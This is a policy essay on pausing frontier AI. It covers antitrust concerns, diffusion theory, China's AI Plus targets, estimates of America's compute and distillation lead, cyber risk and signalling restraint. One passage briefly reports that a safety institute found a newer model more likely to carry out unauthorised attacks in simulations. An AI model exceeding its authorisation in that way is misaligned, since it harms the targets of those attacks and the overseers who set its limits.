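Smaller developers were among the first to object to Amodei's proposal. NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* quotes David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, which develops open-source AI with backing from the United Arab Emirates. He estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and expects that in an industry-wide freeze, whoever has the strongest model will dominate the market. Nick Frosst, co-founder of Cohere, says a private, blanket slowdown would lock in the advantage of the laboratories that already have the most computing power, capital and distribution. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, fears that smaller rivals would have to sell themselves to the leading companies or close.

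How far they are right depends on what the rule forbids. Bellamy's six-month gap stays open if everybody stops training, but his institute can close it if the rule only forbids going beyond the best existing model. Frosst's point about capital and distribution would still apply. In 2026 each company paused alone rather than under either kind of rule, which if anything gave everyone behind it a few weeks to catch up.

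The leaders may also have had less to lose than usual by slowing down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic called for slower progress while it was winning the race, had just had two profitable quarters and was preparing to sell shares. In CNA's *‘Trading chaos for reliability’*, the economist Li Jia says that the rising cost of training isn't financially sustainable, so economic incentives and the safety case both favour slowing down. A company that already wants to spend less on training gives up little by pausing, so its example shouldn't make anyone confident that rivals would lose as little.

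On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in Northern California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, mainly through their chiefs' public replies to Amodei's essay on 12 September, and that this reduces the value of paid subscriptions. Huamani (2026) explains in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing to slow down together, not to a company slowing down by itself for safety's sake.

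That distinction complicates Amodei's plan, because acting together is supposed to make restraint affordable. He had acknowledged the problem and suggested that the government grant a narrow waiver for safety discussions. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that companies needn't wait for one.

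The suit treats a subscription as partly a payment for future improvement. Caoui estimates that a one-year freeze in model intelligence would cost the average user $23 to $32 a month, which gives a rough idea of what that improvement might be worth. If models improve steadily at that rate, a six-week lag costs each user about $3 a month for as long as it lasts. That is small for one person but adds up over many millions of subscribers, and heavy users would lose more.

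Several of the people CNA interviewed expect users to notice little. Jonathan Lee of Concordia AI, which works on AI governance, thinks the laboratories will feel a slowdown most. Gary Gardiner, a director at a cybersecurity distributor, says most users use very little of what AI can do for them, but he adds that research, including medical research, could suffer. Mia Liu, who runs a start-up that builds on other companies' models, would welcome a slower pace because every big upgrade forces her to test her product again. Her interests differ from those of Cohere or Bellamy's institute, which have to sell their own models.

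Manu Kapur, director of the Singapore-ETH Centre, argues that slowing frontier AI development could speed up the productive use of AI by giving organisations time to redesign work and develop skills around existing systems. The 2026 pauses can't show whether he is right, because few organisations can redesign their work in six weeks, and new models kept arriving while OpenAI and Anthropic were supposedly slowing down.

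## Historical and strategic evidence on rivalry between states

A government that believes it is in a race with another state has more to fear from slowing down than a company does. It might feel less need to race if the AI it already had were making the country richer and its industry stronger. The best-developed reason to think so is the argument by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, that national power comes more from spreading a general-purpose technology through the economy than from inventing it first.

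A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, keeps improving, has uses in most industries and makes other inventions more useful. According to an older theory, a country rises by dominating a few new industries before others can copy them. Ding thinks a broad supply of ordinary engineers who can fit the technology to factories and offices matters more. He also thinks the benefits take decades to arrive, according to a review of his book (IMF, 2024).

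### How the United States overtook Britain

The United States replaced Britain as the leading economy between 1870 and 1914. In an interview with The Wire China, Ding says that the country was then very far from the scientific frontier, while Britain and Germany had the advantage in new chemistry. American factories were better at using machine tools, which shape metal and wood precisely enough to make parts interchangeable. Workers no longer had to file each part until it fitted, and the same methods could make products as different as sewing machines and bicycles.

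Britain, France and Germany had very sophisticated machine tools too. In Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal*, Ding explains that Britain and Germany used them less widely than the United States because Britain trained too few mechanical engineers, while Germany trained plenty who concentrated on theory and had weak links to industry. American colleges taught practical engineering to large numbers of people, and American manufacturers agreed on standards for components such as screw threads. By 1907, American factories had more than twice as much machine horsepower per worker as British or German ones, according to Knowt's *The Innovation Fallacy*, though these are unsigned study notes.

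Ding's article *The Rise and Fall of Technological Leadership* examines one case from each of three industrial revolutions: Britain's rise in the early nineteenth century, the American case, and Japan's challenge to the United States in the late twentieth century. In each, he tests his explanation against the older one. Japan is especially useful because the older theory predicted a rise that did not happen. Japanese firms led the world in consumer electronics, but computers spread faster and more widely through the American economy. Three cases can't settle much, so Ding also compares computerisation statistically across a larger group of countries.

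Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) criticise Ding in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a set of reviews with his reply. David Kang thinks Japan fell short of America because it had far fewer people and avoided economic reform. Ding answers that Japan still came close, with total output reaching 71% of America's in the early 1990s.

Daniel Drezner's criticism matters more here. He thinks the theory explains the past but is of little use for policy, because nobody can reliably identify a general-purpose technology in advance and the benefits take longer to arrive than politicians can wait. If Ding is right, a country that paused frontier development and spent 20 years applying its existing models could end up stronger than a rival that kept building new models but neglected to apply them. But that won't reassure a president who fears what the rival might do in the next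 two years.

Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen suggest in the same set of reviews that AI could also break the historical pattern. Machine tools couldn't train the engineers who installed them, but if a stronger AI system can do much of the work of adapting itself to a factory, the country with the best model might also spread AI through its economy fastest. Ding's distinction between inventing a technology and spreading it would then matter much less.

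### China's AI Plus targets

China's AI Plus policy resembles Ding's advice. Under the State Council's (2025) plan, use of AI agents and new smart devices should exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The plan covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. A related manufacturing plan, translated by Georgetown University's CSET, calls for three to five general-purpose models in deep use and specialised models for every sector.

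It isn't clear what the 70% is a percentage of. Matt Sheehan, in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, explains that such targets are often too vague to measure and matter mainly as a signal. Local officials respond with subsidies, purchases and pilot projects, and private investors follow. Sheehan thinks earlier campaigns of this kind had real effects. Writing in September 2025, he gave three reasons why this one might not:

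- Government revenue had fallen from about 25% of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19%, so local governments had less to spend.
- Investment in Chinese AI companies had dropped from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024, and many investors no longer trusted the government.
- Fitting AI into a factory is far harder than connecting a restaurant to a payment app, as an earlier campaign had done.

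The investment problem has eased since then. Global Times' *China's generative AI user base exceeds 700 million in H1* (2026) puts AI investment at about 250 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, 82% more than in all of 2025, though this figure may include more kinds of investment than Sheehan's.

There is less evidence on delivery. Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026) reports that an industry ministry official said in late 2026 that over 30% of manufacturers above a certain size used AI. Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026) reports that the ministry also gave a figure of over 30% in July, but for large and medium-sized enterprises, so the two figures can't show how fast use is growing. Both also come through a state-run newspaper, and neither measures how heavily firms use AI.

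Personal use has grown quickly. The Straits Times' *Users of generative AI in China surges by over 100 million* (2026) reports more than 700 million users in June, up from 602 million six months earlier. But while 76% of users ask AI questions, only 32.5% use it for work summaries, minutes or slides. China thus seems to share American firms' problem of wide but shallow use. If the share of manufacturers using AI is any guide, China is far from 70% with a year to go.

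China is also still pursuing frontier AI. In the same document, the State Council calls for stronger basic models, breakthroughs in AI chips and very large computing clusters. It expects demand for new applications to produce scientific and technical breakthroughs, so the rebound is intended. Sheehan notes that the document doesn't mention AGI and focuses relatively little on frontier models, but he can't rule out a separate, less public effort. A country can pursue both applications and frontier development, and success at one may fund the other.

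### American fear of losing the lead

Donald Trump rejected calls for a slowdown in September 2026 because he wants to stay ahead of China. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. His former AI adviser David Sacks has said the United States is only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts".

In testimony to a US commission on relations with China, Lohn (2026) describes American companies as racing for the most capable AI regardless of cost, while China seems to be racing for something else. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* adds that American companies have used the idea of a race to seek military contracts and resist regulation, though officials may still sincerely believe the race is real.

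It is also unclear how large a lead would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian reports asking people in Washington this question and getting no clear answer. Qian attributes part of the anxiety to the belief that China is better at everything except frontier models, which would make the frontier the one advantage America must keep. Qian thinks people often mistake China's plans and pilot projects for achievements.

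Getting more value from existing and specialised systems could reduce this fear. If American factories and hospitals visibly made good use of AI, a lead in frontier AI would look less like the country's only advantage. But better use of AI in China would increase Washington's fear, even if the models were years old.

### How much of its lead the United States would lose

In December 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk examined what would happen to Chinese AI if the United States slowed down. It started from Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. Epoch measures this gap using public release dates, but American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk therefore added about two months to Epoch's estimate to approximate the true lead.

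Chinese laboratories also learn a lot from American ones. In *distillation*, a laboratory sends a stronger model millions of questions and trains its own model on the answers. A laboratory can also copy proven methods, buy training data after the price has dropped, or steal secrets. ChinaTalk compares this to a cyclist saving energy by riding behind the leader. Without these advantages, Chinese laboratories would be an estimated 13 to 14 months behind.

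The longer figure builds on work by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. Based on how AI capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, that should give them a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months, but the evidence is scarce and comes partly from experiments by the Chinese company DeepSeek.

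If every doubling of computing power is worth the same number of months, an American advantage of $R$ times gives a lag of

$$L = 13 \times \frac{\log_2 R}{\log_2 16} = 3.25 \log_2 R$$

months. Distillation is then worth two doublings. This agrees with 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, which compares it to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The table applies the formula to a cut in American computing power. These are new calculations, not ChinaTalk's.

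| Computing power that US laboratories keep | Lag from computing power alone | Lag if distillation still wins back 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| All | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 9.8 months | 3.3 months |
| A quarter | 6.5 months | none |

Giving up half the computing power removes only a quarter of the lead that computing power provides, which supports ChinaTalk's view that under such limits the United States would lose a chunk of its lead but probably not all of it. The loss is half of the lead that remains after distillation, though. The last column is probably too pessimistic, since Chinese laboratories would have less to learn from American models as the gap closed.

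ChinaTalk is more optimistic about a rule that lets companies keep training but makes them wait longer before releasing each model. If Chinese progress depends on copying released models, a six-month delay also deprives Chinese laboratories of about six months of fresh models to copy. The true gap might then stay the same or even widen. But as Lohn points out, China can't find out what an unreleased model can do without stealing it. Longer delays would therefore make good security more important.

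On these estimates, if American laboratories stopped completely, Chinese ones might catch up in 7 to 14 months, depending on how much they could still learn from existing models. A pause of a few months would therefore be much safer for the American lead than one of several years. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably regulate without first reaching an agreement with China. It expects American laboratories to lose revenue, but not necessarily to Chinese companies.

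Several of the assumptions could fail. Chinese laboratories might be unusually good at saving computing power, though ChinaTalk argues that laboratories with more computing power can run more experiments and so find more savings. Distillation may also be getting harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data harvested this way by 90% to 99%. But Chinese users can buy access through resellers, and the actions a model takes while writing code remain visible even when its reasoning is hidden. Chinese laboratories seem to have copied the most in programming, which is also the most useful skill for AI research.

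Selling the newest models more widely can make it easier for rivals to copy them, because a laboratory has to use a model to distil it. Anthropic says Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. Wider use of older models teaches Chinese laboratories much less, since they have already had time to learn from them. From this point of view, getting more value from sub-frontier AI is a safer way to gain AI's economic benefits than selling the newest model to everyone.

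### Where being ahead matters in itself

In a cyberattack, even a few months' lead could decide whether the attack works. Breaking into a protected network takes many steps, such as finding a flaw, stealing a password and moving from one machine to the next. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps, and a model has one try at each, with probability $p$ of success. The chance that it completes the whole attack is $p^{20}$. One model generation could raise $p$ from 90% to 97%, which would raise the chance of completing the attack from 12% to 54%.

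The UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released only about two months before. That result depends on what a model tends to do as well as what it can do, and a simulation may be easier to attack than a real network with alert staff. Still, the result suggests that a government can't assume next year's attacks will resemble this year's.

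Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* describes a scenario governments might fear, in which the best model can break into any system defended by a weaker one. The country with that model could wipe out its rival's bank records, and the rival could not strike back in kind. If AI instead mostly helped defenders find and repair flaws before anyone could use them, cyberattacks would become less important.

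Wide deployment of existing defensive tools would help with ordinary weaknesses. Oleksandr Yaremchuk of Manifold Security says in TechRadar's article that during the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents ran for days through an unmonitored system with login details that nobody had changed. Preventing that doesn't take a frontier model. Existing models can also find many flaws in software. The Chinese company Z.ai says its open model GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on one test of this skill, compared with the 83.8% it reported for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5, but nobody has independently verified the results.

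After a flaw is found, someone has to write a repair and get it installed on every affected machine, including old hospital equipment that staff can't easily switch off. Lohn mentions a backlog of thousands of newly discovered vulnerabilities at AI companies, which makes the companies attractive targets for theft. AI labour could speed up writing and testing the repairs, but it would probably help less with installing them, for the same reasons that organisations are slow to adopt AI in general.

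Suppose, as an invented example, that defenders in such a programme use an existing model to find and repair 900 of the 1,000 serious flaws in a country's software. A rival with the same model would probably find few of the remaining 100. A rival with a model one generation ahead might find 50 of them, and it may need only one. Defensive deployment would therefore protect well against criminals and countries with similar models, but much less against a rival with a stronger one. It would work best during a pause that both countries kept, because defenders could continue repairing flaws while the attackers' models stayed the same.

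No one seems to have published a test of whether wide use of existing defences offsets one generation of progress in attack. Until someone does, military planners will probably assume it doesn't.

Getting more value from existing and specialised systems can therefore reduce the pressure to race that comes from wanting growth, better public services and a stronger industrial base. It does little to reduce the fear that a rival will gain a decisive military or cyber lead. A richer country can afford more defences, but it also has more to lose. The two-country game has the same difficulty, since a benefit that a country keeps even if it rushes gives it little reason to hold back.

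### Whether restraint reassures a rival

A country might try to reduce that fear by visibly holding back. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study a related but different kind of restraint, in which the United States would convince other countries that it won't use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could do so easily. It wouldn't have to slow development. They worry that a country expecting American dominance might attack first, and they look for promises that such a country could believe.

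One might expect a pause to be convincing because it is expensive. Patell and Guest explain why a cost that a country pays whatever it does later reveals little about its intentions. Let $g_R$ be what a peaceful country gains by reassuring its rival, and $g_A$ what an aggressive country gains by doing the same. Paying a cost $s$ tells the two apart only if

$$g_A < s < g_R$$

But the aggressive country gains more from being left alone until it is strong enough to dominate, so $g_A$ is larger than $g_R$ and no such cost exists. The aggressive country would accept any cost that the peaceful one would, then break its word. A peaceful government might also change its mind once it had overwhelming power, or lose office to a more aggressive one.

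Besides signalling intentions, a pause stops the country, while it lasts, from moving towards overwhelming power by training stronger models. That could reassure a rival that trusts nobody, provided the rival can check. Checking would be hard. According to Patell and Guest, an outsider would have to examine the known AI systems and rule out secret ones, which might require tracking much of the country's computing power. The country could also restart training whenever it chose.

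Patell and Guest are more hopeful when they drop the assumption that American dominance is certain. China may doubt that AI can provide such power, that the United States will get it first, or that Americans would want to use it that way. A modest gain in trust might then be enough to prevent an attack. They suggest combining several measures, including diplomacy and rules requiring AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty. More speculatively, the United States could hand over assets it would lose if it broke its promise.

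Existing AI has a small part in this. Patell and Guest note that diplomats could emphasise shared benefits, such as progress against disease. Offering China useful medical systems would be a practical way to do so. But they warn that AI-assisted research can lead to new weapons even if the AI refuses to design any. A huge American programme in biology or materials science might improve medicine everywhere and still worry the Chinese military.

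So far, American calls for a slowdown don't seem to have reassured China. TechRadar reports that Beijing dismissed them as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". In Global Times' *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, the Chinese industry analyst Ma Jihua says American companies want everyone else to slow down while they keep going. These statements may be partly propaganda, but Amodei's September essay did combine slower development with tighter controls on chip exports to China. He also wants to keep the lead over autocracies as large as possible.

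His reason is that a larger lead gives the United States more time to slow down safely. Noahpinion also argues that China is more likely to cooperate if America is comfortably ahead. But Beijing would find it hard to distinguish a slowdown that comes with export controls from an attempt to stay ahead with less effort. China would have more reason to trust the United States if it could inspect American computing centres and if the limits applied to both countries, though the United States would then have to give up some of the secrecy that protects its lead.
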